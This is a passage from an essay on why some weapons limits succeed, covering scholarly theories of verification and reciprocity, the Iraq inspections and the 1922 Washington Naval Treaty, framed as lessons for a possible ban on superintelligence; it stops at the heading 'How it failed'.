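# When states accept binding limits on useful weapons, and what this implies for a ban on superintelligence

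## How scholars explain which weapons limits succeed

Arms control is any agreement or mutual restraint that limits the development, number, deployment or use of weapons. States have banned poison gas, biological weapons and lasers designed to blind, and they have capped battleships and nuclear missiles. Their attempts to restrain bombers and submarines in wartime failed, and they have never limited most weapons. Several scholars have compared these cases to explain why some limits hold. Their answers also bear on proposals to ban superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) before anyone builds it.

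The horror of a weapon does not fully explain whether states give it up. Nuclear weapons kill more civilians than gas and do more lasting damage to the land, yet nearly every state has renounced gas while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, the defence analysts Scharre and Lamberth (2022) attribute the difference to military value, meaning how much a state thinks a weapon adds to its power to win or deter wars. Nuclear weapons offer a decisive advantage that no other weapon provides. But Scharre and Lamberth think gas is useful too, because the threat of it forces enemy troops into masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. They argue that military value cannot be the whole explanation, since far more armies would then use gas.

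### Kinds of limit, and what makes one binding

Scharre and Lamberth sort weapons limits by the stage in a weapon's life at which they apply. Non-proliferation rules apply earliest and keep states from getting the underlying technology, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does. A ban allows the technology but forbids the weapon, as do the treaties on anti-personnel landmines and on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. A cap allows the weapon but limits how many a state may have, as the New START treaty did for American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Rules on use apply only in war. One required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship.

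The law professor Sean Watts surveyed the history of weapons law in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015). He concluded that states will sometimes accept rules on the use of a weapon they have fielded widely, but seldom a ban on it. Yet these rules seem harder to keep than bans. Scharre and Lamberth find that total bans have survived war better than rules that permit a weapon against some targets and forbid it against others, because armies at war tend to widen the range of permitted targets.

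A binding limit on weapons is weaker than a domestic law because no court can compel a great power to give up a weapon. A state that ratifies a treaty accepts a legal duty, and if it breaches that duty, other states may consider themselves released from theirs. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas, would cease to bind them if another state broke it. Such restraint depends on reciprocity, with each side holding back because it expects the other to do so and fears retaliation in kind if it does not.

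Scharre and Lamberth go further and conclude that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding treaties when they used gas in the First World War and bombed undefended cities in the Second. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement begun in 1985 to restrict exports useful for chemical and biological weapons, has worked without a treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union held back from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs by tacit understanding. Fear of retaliation explains the record better. Germany killed with gas on a vast scale in the Second World War but never used it against a power that could retaliate in kind. Syria's ruler Bashar al-Assad gassed his own people, who also could not retaliate in kind.

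The best statistical evidence comes from the political scientist James Morrow and suggests a somewhat larger role for the law. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter version of Lamberth and Scharre's argument, cites his study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. According to *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review in the New Rambler Review, Morrow split each war into pairs of opponents and scored each state's compliance on nine subjects, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians. But in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) also found that reciprocity worked more strongly when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies were more likely to comply if they had ratified, but ratification made no difference for other governments. In a later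 book, Morrow (2014) argues that ratification creates a shared expectation that both sides will follow the rules if war comes, and that the threat of a response in kind reinforces that expectation.

On Morrow's account, the legal form helps reciprocity work. Scharre and Lamberth are more dismissive of legal form, but Morrow is probably nearer the truth. His data cover conduct in war, though, so they provide little direct evidence about whether states will refrain from building a weapon in peacetime. Parts of the law of war also require restraint unconditionally. The Geneva Conventions promise protection whatever the enemy does, though the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) argues that expectations of mutual restraint remain central to how states and soldiers judge fairness.

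How heavy the threat of retaliation must be depends on how much a treaty asks. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, modelled this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but both do better over many rounds if neither cheats. Suppose a cheat gains G in the round when it cheats. The other side then punishes it by abandoning restraint for T rounds, and the cheat loses L in each of them. Players care less about later rounds, so a discount factor δ, a number below 1, shrinks each future loss. Cheating does not pay as long as

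G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

A more ambitious treaty raises both sides of this inequality, but it raises the temptation G faster than the benefit L that a cheat would forfeit. In the model's worked example of a tariff agreement, with δ at 0.95, the threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of endless punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Those figures are for an invented trade deal and do not transfer to weapons, but it still holds that the more a state gives up, the heavier the threat needed to make it comply. The model also assumes later rounds. If a secret breach gave one side a weapon that decided the contest at once, the other would have no chance to punish it.

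### Three lists of conditions

Three attempts to explain which weapons states will limit are most relevant here. Watts reviewed the treaties and failed proposals on about thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison and the crossbow to nuclear arms, looking for qualities of the weapons themselves that separated the "regulation-tolerant" from the "regulation-resistant". He identified six: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety.

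Watts considers effectiveness the most important factor, and by it he means either access to enemies whom other weapons cannot reach or the power to dominate or win outright. Incendiary weapons could reach troops in trenches and bunkers, and they remain lawful against soldiers despite long campaigns to outlaw them. Nuclear weapons are his example of the power to dominate or win, and he expects any new weapon with comparable power to be just as hard to regulate. Wide deployment also makes a ban harder, as does disruptiveness, the capacity to upset a military or social order. The medieval Church's ban on the crossbow, which Watts reads as a defence of the mounted nobility, never took hold.

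Medical compatibility means that field hospitals can treat the wounds a weapon causes. States have mostly not regulated weapons that inflict ordinary trauma, but they readily gave up weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Notoriety, or public disapproval of a weapon, helps limits succeed. Novelty has had mixed effects. States accepted early rules on aerial bombardment and gas but resisted early rules on submarines and nuclear weapons.

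The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof had a narrower question, whether states could ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each one. To answer it, Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, compared nine earlier bans, proposed or enacted. She counts four as failures: those on crossbows, aerial bombardment, submarines and nuclear weapons. The other five, on cluster munitions, landmines, biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers, succeeded at least in part. By success she means that states enacted the ban and that it reduced use of the weapon. Eight traits seemed to her to raise the odds:

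- the weapon causes unnecessary suffering
- it is inherently indiscriminate
- it is ineffective
- other means can achieve the same military end
- the ban is clear and narrow
- earlier rules cover the same or similar weapons
- the public and campaigning groups care
- enough states, and the right ones, commit themselves

In her comments on the list, Crootof notes that campaigners claim unnecessary suffering or indiscriminate effects in nearly every case, so those claims predict little by themselves. Most of the failed bans targeted weapons that were highly effective and had no substitute at the time. The ban on blinding lasers, by contrast, left armies free to dazzle an enemy temporarily. Crootof calls state commitment the best indicator, which is hard to dispute but comes close to restating the outcome.

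Scharre and Lamberth built on both lists and on a longer run of cases, from ancient prohibitions on poison to modern export controls. They divide the conditions for success into the desirability of arms control and its feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of destabilising a crisis or a political order. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear line, keep to it and verify that others do, and on how many states must take part. Arms control is most likely to succeed when both are high.

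The division helps because it separates limits that states did not want from limits they wanted but could not make work. The rule that submarines surface and give warning was the second kind. Germany at first tried to follow it, but found that doing so exposed its boats to even lightly armed merchant ships.

### Five conditions

The three lists overlap and can be reduced to five conditions. A limit is more likely to succeed when the weapon has low military value, the line between permitted and forbidden is clear, and few states have the weapon or could build it soon. It also helps if the parties can verify compliance well, using anything from satellites and spies to on-site inspectors, and if the weapon carries a stigma. A stigma is a shared judgement that the weapon is illegitimate, which gives states a reason not to have or use it, however useful it is.

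| Condition | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effectiveness, disruptiveness | Ineffectiveness, other means to the same end | Military value |
| Clarity of the line | None | Clear and narrow wording | Clarity |
| Number of possessors | Deployment, in part | Commitment of enough relevant states | Number of states needed |
| Verification | None | None, though a clear line exposes breaches | Ability to verify |
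| Stigma | Notoriety, medical compatibility | Suffering, indiscriminate effects, public concern | Perceived horribleness |

Only Scharre and Lamberth list verification as a separate factor. Watts and Crootof were writing mainly about the law of war, where the victims of a forbidden weapon usually know it has been used. But when states consider promising not to build something in peacetime, they may refuse to agree unless they can check that others are complying.

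One drawback of the reduction is that it omits reciprocity, because reciprocity is a relation between states, not a property of weapons. Reciprocity still matters through the other conditions, since a state can retaliate only against a breach it has detected, and can hold one rival to a bargain more easily than twenty.

A weapon that resembles nothing already forbidden also gets no help from earlier bans, which is a bigger loss. The old taboo on poison probably eased the way to the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the landmine treaty of 1997 probably made the cluster munitions treaty of 2008 possible. Crootof cautions, though, that states were fairly willing to forbid bombing from balloons, but that precedent had little influence once they had aeroplanes.

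These explanations also leave out a state's ability to comply, or at best treat it as part of how clear the limit is. A government may want to keep a rule and still break it. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then launched the Blitz, ending a restraint that both governments had wanted.

People may find a weapon horrible before any treaty exists, but Crootof notes that a ban can itself create or deepen the stigma, as many observers think the landmine treaty did. Where that happened, the resulting stigma may explain why states kept complying, but it cannot explain why they signed.

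### How far to trust the lists

These explanations rest on few cases. Crootof considers nine bans and eight traits without weighting the traits, so an analyst can explain almost any outcome by stressing whichever trait fits. She acknowledges that her list is not exhaustive and that it would not be wrong to regard each ban as unique.

*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, tests a theory about verification against every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, by their count 24 technologies in 29 episodes. They asked how easily an observer can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is used across the armed forces and the economy. They scored 23 episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. This sample is much better than nine chosen cases. But Vaynman and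 Volpe did the scoring themselves, and they mainly scored whether states reached an agreement and how they designed it, rather than whether it held.

Watts and Crootof derived their conditions from the same cases the conditions are used to explain, and a larger sample would not remove that circularity. Exceptions also tend to be explained afterwards. Poison, for example, disrupts political order, so by Watts's criteria states should have resisted a rule against it, yet the rule is among the oldest. Watts replies that poison disrupts through assassination rather than in open battle. He may be right, but he could hardly have drawn that distinction without already knowing that states had accepted the rule. It is fairer to test their theories by their predictions. Crootof predicted in 2015 that states were unlikely to conclude a successful ban on autonomous weapons, and Watts's expectation about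 future war-winning weapons could equally be proved wrong.

Military value, the condition most consistent across all three lists, is also the easiest to adjust in hindsight. Watts says that gas never offered enough advantage to count as effective, and treats the ban as a sign of that. Crootof says that gas has proved useful in many situations, and treats the ban as an exception to the rule that effective weapons survive. Scharre and Lamberth agree with her that it is useful. If three careful readings of one much-studied weapon can differ this much, the claim that states ban what does not work risks becoming circular, with the ban itself taken as proof that the weapon did not work.

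Governments also misjudge a weapon's value. The delegates at The Hague in 1899 did not foresee how weak defences against air attack would prove. The best remedy is to judge value by what governments believed when they decided whether to accept a limit, using their papers and arms programmes as evidence, and not by what later wars revealed.

The most damaging objection is that states may comply with a treaty because it requires little of them, so compliance alone does not show success. Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who had noticed that states mostly comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She hears about as many mistakes at concerts there as in a rival district that has made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsing is a waste. But the orchestras in her district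 may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and may choose those that require little. The proper measure of success is the depth of cooperation, which Downs and colleagues define as the difference between what a treaty requires and what states would have done without it.

Some celebrated arms agreements seem to have required little of the states that signed them. The Soviet-American interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, including those the Soviet Union was still building. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more, and it also had the most violations.

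Success also depends on a treaty's purpose. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes treaties meant to disarm from those meant to make a first strike less tempting and those meant to hold a rival back. The Washington treaty limited Japan to six tons of major warships for every ten allowed to Britain or the United States. Someone who wanted disarmament would judge it differently from someone who wanted an edge over Japan.

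Defenders of the lists reasonably reply that the cynical reading explains too little. If states limited only weapons they did not want, armies would use gas far more often than they do, and the United States would not have announced in 2014 that it would stop producing and acquiring anti-personnel mines, which it still insisted had military value. The cynical reading also doesn't explain why states sometimes fail to agree on limits they have reason to want. Vaynman and Volpe point to anti-satellite weapons, which both superpowers saw reason to limit. Talks failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and they trace the failures to verification, so feasibility evidently matters as well as what states want.

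Downs and colleagues accept that some arms treaties made deep cuts. The 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the 1991 START treaty cut long-range nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent. They doubt only how much these cuts show, because the Soviet system soon ceased to exist and its later behaviour could not be used for comparison. That doubt is fair, and it applies to most of the record on weapons limits. The strongest evidence comes from cases in which a government had a weapon or could soon have had it, believed at the time that it was valuable, and accepted a limit anyway.

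## Why inspection can prevent agreement: the theory, and Iraq from 1991 to 2003

A government may need to send inspectors into a rival's factories and bases to be sure the rival is keeping a weapons limit, and what the inspectors see could help their government win a war. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control.

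Arming is expensive, and in principle two rivals could save the money by negotiating the outcome that an arms race would give them. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explains too little, because it doesn't account for why a state that intends to comply would refuse to prove it by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

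### The model

In their model, one state may arm and another watches it. Each round they divide a disputed prize worth one unit. The watching state can offer the other a share or take costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the other state decides, in order, whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to spend money on trying to arm. The watching state has only some chance of noticing an attempt before it succeeds. Once an attempt succeeds, both states know, and the newly armed state can demand a larger share from then on.

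With no agreement, the first state tries to arm and the second either puts up with it or responds at a cost to both. An agreement avoids those costs. The watching state offers a larger share as a reward for restraint and withdraws it if it catches the other cheating. Suppose it relies on unilateral monitoring, meaning satellites, interception, spies and other methods that need no help from the other side. Then a deal is possible only if

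δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the discount factor on later rounds, as in Downs and colleagues' model
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given round
- τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded
- S is the surplus, the value the two states save between them by keeping the deal, and so the most that the watching state can offer as a reward
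- k is the cost of one round's attempt
- W is what the arming state can expect once it has the weapon
- V is what it can expect if the deal collapses before it has the weapon

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of trying to get it. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. A state that cheats loses the reward if it gets the weapon, because the weapon is then visible, and also if it fails and the watching state notices the attempt.

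To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, let δ be 0.9, λ 0.2, k 0.1 and S 1.2. If the cheat would gain 4 units from the weapon (W − V), the temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.1, or 0.62. The expected penalty is 0.216 + 0.864τ, so detection must be at least 47 per cent likely in each round. If the cheat would gain 6 units, the temptation rises to 0.98 and detection must be at least 88 per cent likely. Spies and satellites might be enough to reach the first figure, but reaching the second may well require inspectors.

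So the more valuable a weapon is, the more monitoring a limit on it requires. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a state skilled in nuclear technology needs less monitoring under a limit of a hundred warheads than under a ban, because a few hidden warheads matter far more when the other side has none.

If unilateral monitoring falls short, the state that might arm can let inspectors in, which raises τ. The deal must then also meet a second condition, on security: it must have enough value to give each side at least what it could get by walking away. The watching state may learn from inspections how to fight the other more effectively, and might then do better by attacking or building up its own arms than by keeping the deal. The inspected state can throw the inspectors out and arm openly. The first condition therefore sets a minimum level of openness, and the second sets a maximum. When the minimum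 is above the maximum, the two states cannot agree, although both would gain from a deal they could trust.

Coe and Vaynman find, however, that if inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, the two sides could always reach a deal, even over a weapon that would decide a war and that the watching state could answer only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would see any cheating begin at once and could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. Signing would therefore leave it no worse off, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. This finding goes against Watts's expectation that war-winning weapons will resist regulation. On Coe and Vaynman's account, high military value makes inspection more necessary but does not rule out a limit.

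However, Coe and Vaynman's result depends on each round being short, so that a state has little chance of finishing a weapon before its rival can react. In the illustration, where each round brings a one-in-five chance of success, a gain above about 6.6 units would make cheating worthwhile even if detection were certain. The result therefore covers a decisive weapon that takes many rounds to build, but not one that a state might complete before anyone could act on the warning.

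The severity of the trade-off depends on where inspectors must go and what else they would find there. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear bomb, with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Fissile material is produced slowly, in a few large reactors and enrichment plants. But a state could do the final assembly of a weapon quickly, in a small space at any of its military bases, so the second ban would require inspectors to look around many of them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran fits this pattern, since it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. The trade-off also depends on the kind of state, because inspectors reveal little new about a country with a free press and privately owned plants, but much more about a secretive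 one.

Better instruments can make agreement easier or harder. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that the effect depends on whether the inspected state can verify what an instrument collects. Engineers have designed "information barriers" that confirm an object is a warhead without revealing its design. A sensor that records more than anyone can check makes agreement harder. Instruments also can't protect every secret. If verifying a limit requires a state to disclose where its bases are, the inspecting side can use those locations as a target list.

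Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They find, for example, that the naval powers could limit battleships because spies could count them in the shipyards. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases are important, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also picked the cases themselves, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

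### Iraq

A neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying would, in theory, avoid the trade-off. The United Nations tried something close to this in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. As the Arms Control Association explains, Iraq bore the burden of proof and had to declare its programmes in full and accept whatever monitoring the inspectors thought necessary. The inspectors came from a new UN commission, UNSCOM, and from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Council could lift economic sanctions if Iraq complied and resort to force if it did not.

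Saddam Hussein seems to have expected inspectors to visit a few times and then clear Iraq, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). His regime secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991, according to a seminar notice for the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*. Because it did so in secret, inspectors could not confirm what had been destroyed. The regime also hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological programme for several years. Outsiders learned the extent of both only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995.

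Iraq obstructed inspectors in the early 1990s because it had things to hide. It is harder to understand why it kept blocking them later, since by 1996 it had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors to protect himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown and backed plotters inside Iraq. To rule out hidden weapons, inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were numerous and big enough to conceal a programme. But he lived in them, so a search would have shown how his guards protected him. Inspectors also needed access to the Special Security Office, which had managed the concealment of the weapons and also ran his bodyguard. His fears were reasonable, since the CIA had placed its own people on inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to contact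 coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to palaces, the security office and similar sites.

American officials mostly missed this and took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Iraqi tactics encouraged the mistake. According to the Foreign Service Journal, guards would hold inspectors at the gate for an hour or two while others "cleansed" the site, and American analysts came to assume that the regime lied because it had weapons to hide. A 2006 CIA review, which the National Security Archive (2012) later obtained, blamed the agency's analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

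They might have learned from the model that a state's refusal to admit monitors is poor evidence of what, if anything, it is hiding. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal a state will shut out monitors even when everyone already knows that it is arming. Such a state has no secret programme to protect, and refuses only because openness would weaken it in a conflict.

The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. A new team arrived in November 2002, and in March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded. The occupiers found no arsenal. Time magazine reported that the war killed 4,486 American troops, 318 allied troops and untold thousands of Iraqis.

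Saddam's conduct has other explanations. After his capture, he told the FBI that he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran guessing (National Security Archive 2013). Coe and Vaynman reject this account, citing research that found ample evidence against it. A prisoner's explanation of his own motives is some evidence, but it deserves some caution. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) puts more weight on sanctions. Each new admission about past weapons made Iraq look less trustworthy and sanctions relief less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. She also stresses that the leadership had trouble controlling its subordinates, who behaved as if they were hiding something even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

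The sanctions explanation fits the model better than Coe and Vaynman allow. A deal needs a reward for compliance, and Iraq had reason to doubt that it would ever receive one. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to search for the weapons after the invasion, reported that the regime refused long-term monitoring until November 1993 because it equated the inspectors' presence with continued sanctions. Fear for Saddam's safety explains very well which sites Iraq closed, but less well why it resisted open-ended monitoring itself.

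Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the war would not have happened. This is the weakest part of their case. Some scholars reply that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons. Coe and Vaynman answer that the Iraq Survey Group proved this at modest cost, but the group worked under American occupation, which no government would accept in a treaty.

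The claim also depends on why the United States invaded. On the blog Duck of Minerva, scholars who treat the war as a failure of bargaining argue that Washington mainly wanted to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. If so, proof of disarmament might have prevented the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, describes a rival school that thinks the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance. If that school is right, proof would have made little difference. The inspections of 2002 and 2003 somewhat support this second view, because inspectors had far better access than before and found no arsenal, but the United States still invaded.

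### Dual-use technology

The difficulty in Iraq came from who occupied the buildings, but in other cases it comes from the technology. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. The two features that Vaynman and Volpe scored make a limit hard to verify in different ways.

They judge how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones by its physical appearance, whether military and civilian versions come off the same production lines, how states deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, states need more intrusive monitoring to detect a breach.

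Wide use of a technology, which Coe and Vaynman call integration, is a problem because inspectors will learn about much else. A visit to a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones could also reveal how many military drones the country could build in wartime, along with commercial secrets about batteries. In their model, technology whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart raises the minimum openness needed to verify an agreement, and wide use lowers the maximum that states will accept.

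| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or on restricted inspection |
| Military and civilian versions hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

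Nuclear technology shows why the two features should be considered separately. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so only inspectors can tell what a state is doing. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so inspectors who visit one learn little about tanks or aircraft. When West Germany was considering the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology. They mentioned no wider military risk, and they saw an advantage in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

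Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of the table a "dead zone". Their best evidence is the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to tell the difference could expose too much. The Biological Weapons Convention is the one agreement in the zone. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because states could not verify it. That seems generous, since states did agree to the ban.

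They expect artificial intelligence to fall in the dead zone too. They argue that military and civilian systems will look alike from outside, and that letting inspectors examine the code could expose the many other systems that depend on it. They suggest regulating what states do with AI rather than what AI they possess, and admit that this would let a state respond only after the damage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is equally pessimistic about AI in general but makes an exception for superintelligence, arguing that control of its development could succeed even under a less than ideal trade-off. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places the data centres that train the most advanced models between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are easy to see but serve many purposes.

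States can escape the dead zone by banning the civilian version of the technology too. Coe and Vaynman note that between the world wars the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made it much easier to catch anyone building tanks. Nobody would have accepted the cost to the civilian economy. Their model leaves out such costs, but these alone may prevent a limit on a technology with great civilian value from succeeding, no matter how good the monitoring is.

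### Domestic politics and opposed aims

Earlier scholars knew that fear of spying hampered arms talks, but many thought domestic politics mattered more. Daley gives the example of negotiations over a nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than scientists' calculations. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

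Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic critics are a problem only because the trade-off is severe. If inspection exposed nothing of value, each government could grant whatever access the other side's hawks demanded. This is partly persuasive, but Khrushchev had already accepted some inspection, and four further visits would probably have added less risk than the first three. In the model, the necessary level of detection is calculated, but in practice politicians choose it, and opponents of a treaty can keep asking for more. Daley argues that the two problems make each other worse. Fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and critics use the doubt to demand access that would allow more spying.

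In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, the former Pentagon official David Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful arms control with China and Russia is impossible, even before inspection is discussed, because they want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to keep. He cites the strategist Colin Gray, who often said that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain or France, but has no need to.

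This goes too far as a general claim. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states that want opposite things can still reach a deal because an arms race costs both of them. Peczeli (2024) points out that great powers have often used arms control to lock in their advantages, so rivals can sign for competitive reasons. Trachtenberg also cites the Soviet record of cheating. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that the superpowers negotiated the 1987 missile treaty at a time of tension, while Soviet breaches of earlier agreements were still unresolved.

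A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that governments must want a deal before they argue about inspection, and that today's leaders do not seem to think going without one will harm them much. It took the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to convince their predecessors of the danger. Governments also hold back because an eager negotiator invites demands for concessions elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman's model excludes this problem by letting one side make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the model, leaders who expect a race to be a small burden see only a small surplus in avoiding it. If the surplus in the earlier illustration were halved, from 1.2 units to 0.6, even certain detection would not deter a state that stood to gain 4.

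## Battleships, submarines and bombers between the world wars

When the main naval powers met in Washington in November 1921, their leaders expected an arms race to be ruinous. The First World War had drained their treasuries, and the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning or building large new battleships. Japan had long aimed at an "eight-eight" fleet. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) describes this as eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old. Governments then measured naval strength in battleships. The treaty these powers signed three months later is the clearest case of states limiting the weapon they valued most.

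The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by telling the other delegations which of their ships they should destroy. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) quotes the historian George Herring as saying that Hughes called for scrapping sixty-six ships. They included four battleships that Britain had not yet begun to build and Japan's battleship *Mutsu*, which schoolchildren had helped to pay for.

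### The Washington treaty

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. Its text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), defines a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun with a calibre above 8 inches. In practice this meant battleships and battle cruisers, which were faster and more lightly armoured. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. Each navy also had a ceiling on its total tonnage, which it would reach as it replaced its older ships.

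| | Capital ships kept at first | Ceiling for capital ships (tons) | Ceiling for aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ceilings for capital ships put the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, with France and Italy at about 1.7 each. With a few exceptions, the parties also promised not to start building new capital ships for ten years.

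The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of every capital ship, built or half-built, that the treaty did not list by name. They could sink a ship, break it up or turn it into a target. They had to remove its guns, ammunition and other fighting equipment within six months of the treaty's entry into force, and finish disposing of it within eighteen. Japan managed to keep the *Mutsu*, while the United States could complete two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones. The wargaming group Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the total to be scrapped at more than 1.6 million tons. If that is right, the five powers agreed to scrap nearly as much tonnage as they kept.

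Two other provisions made the bargain easier to accept. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, which made Japan's smaller fleet safer in its own waters. Each navy could also convert up to two hulls it would otherwise have scrapped into large aircraft carriers. The treaty called existing carriers "experimental", which suggests that its drafters expected much less of them than of battleships.

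The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Before replacing a ship, a party had to tell the others the old ship's name, when it authorised and began building the new one, and the new ship's size. The others had to check this through their own spies, attachés and newspapers.

### Why it held

The number of possessors was small. Only five navies mattered, because the peace treaty of 1919 had already limited Germany's.

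Cost gave each of the five powers a reason to sign. Japan's delegates said they wanted to escape a "burden of defense that stifles our industry", according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Their leader, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that a limit would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan could not have won a building race against the United States, so a guaranteed three-fifths was probably more than it would have had without a treaty. Voters in Britain, France and Italy were tired of high military spending, and politicians expected to gain from cutting it, according to a U.S. Navy history.

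Spies could count battleships in the shipyards, and because each took years to build, a rival would learn of an extra one long before it was ready. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view that inspecting the number of ships and the size of their guns was "clearly unnecessary". American and French officials agreed. The Americans also wanted to avoid inspections because they feared that Japan would learn how weakly they had defended the Philippines.

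Battleships were also easier to limit because they were useful chiefly for defeating other battleships. If every navy cut its fleet in proportion, none became much weaker relative to the rest. The five powers kept battleships and their relative rank, and gave up only the chance to improve that rank. High military value is less of an obstacle to a proportional cap like this than to a ban.

### How it failed

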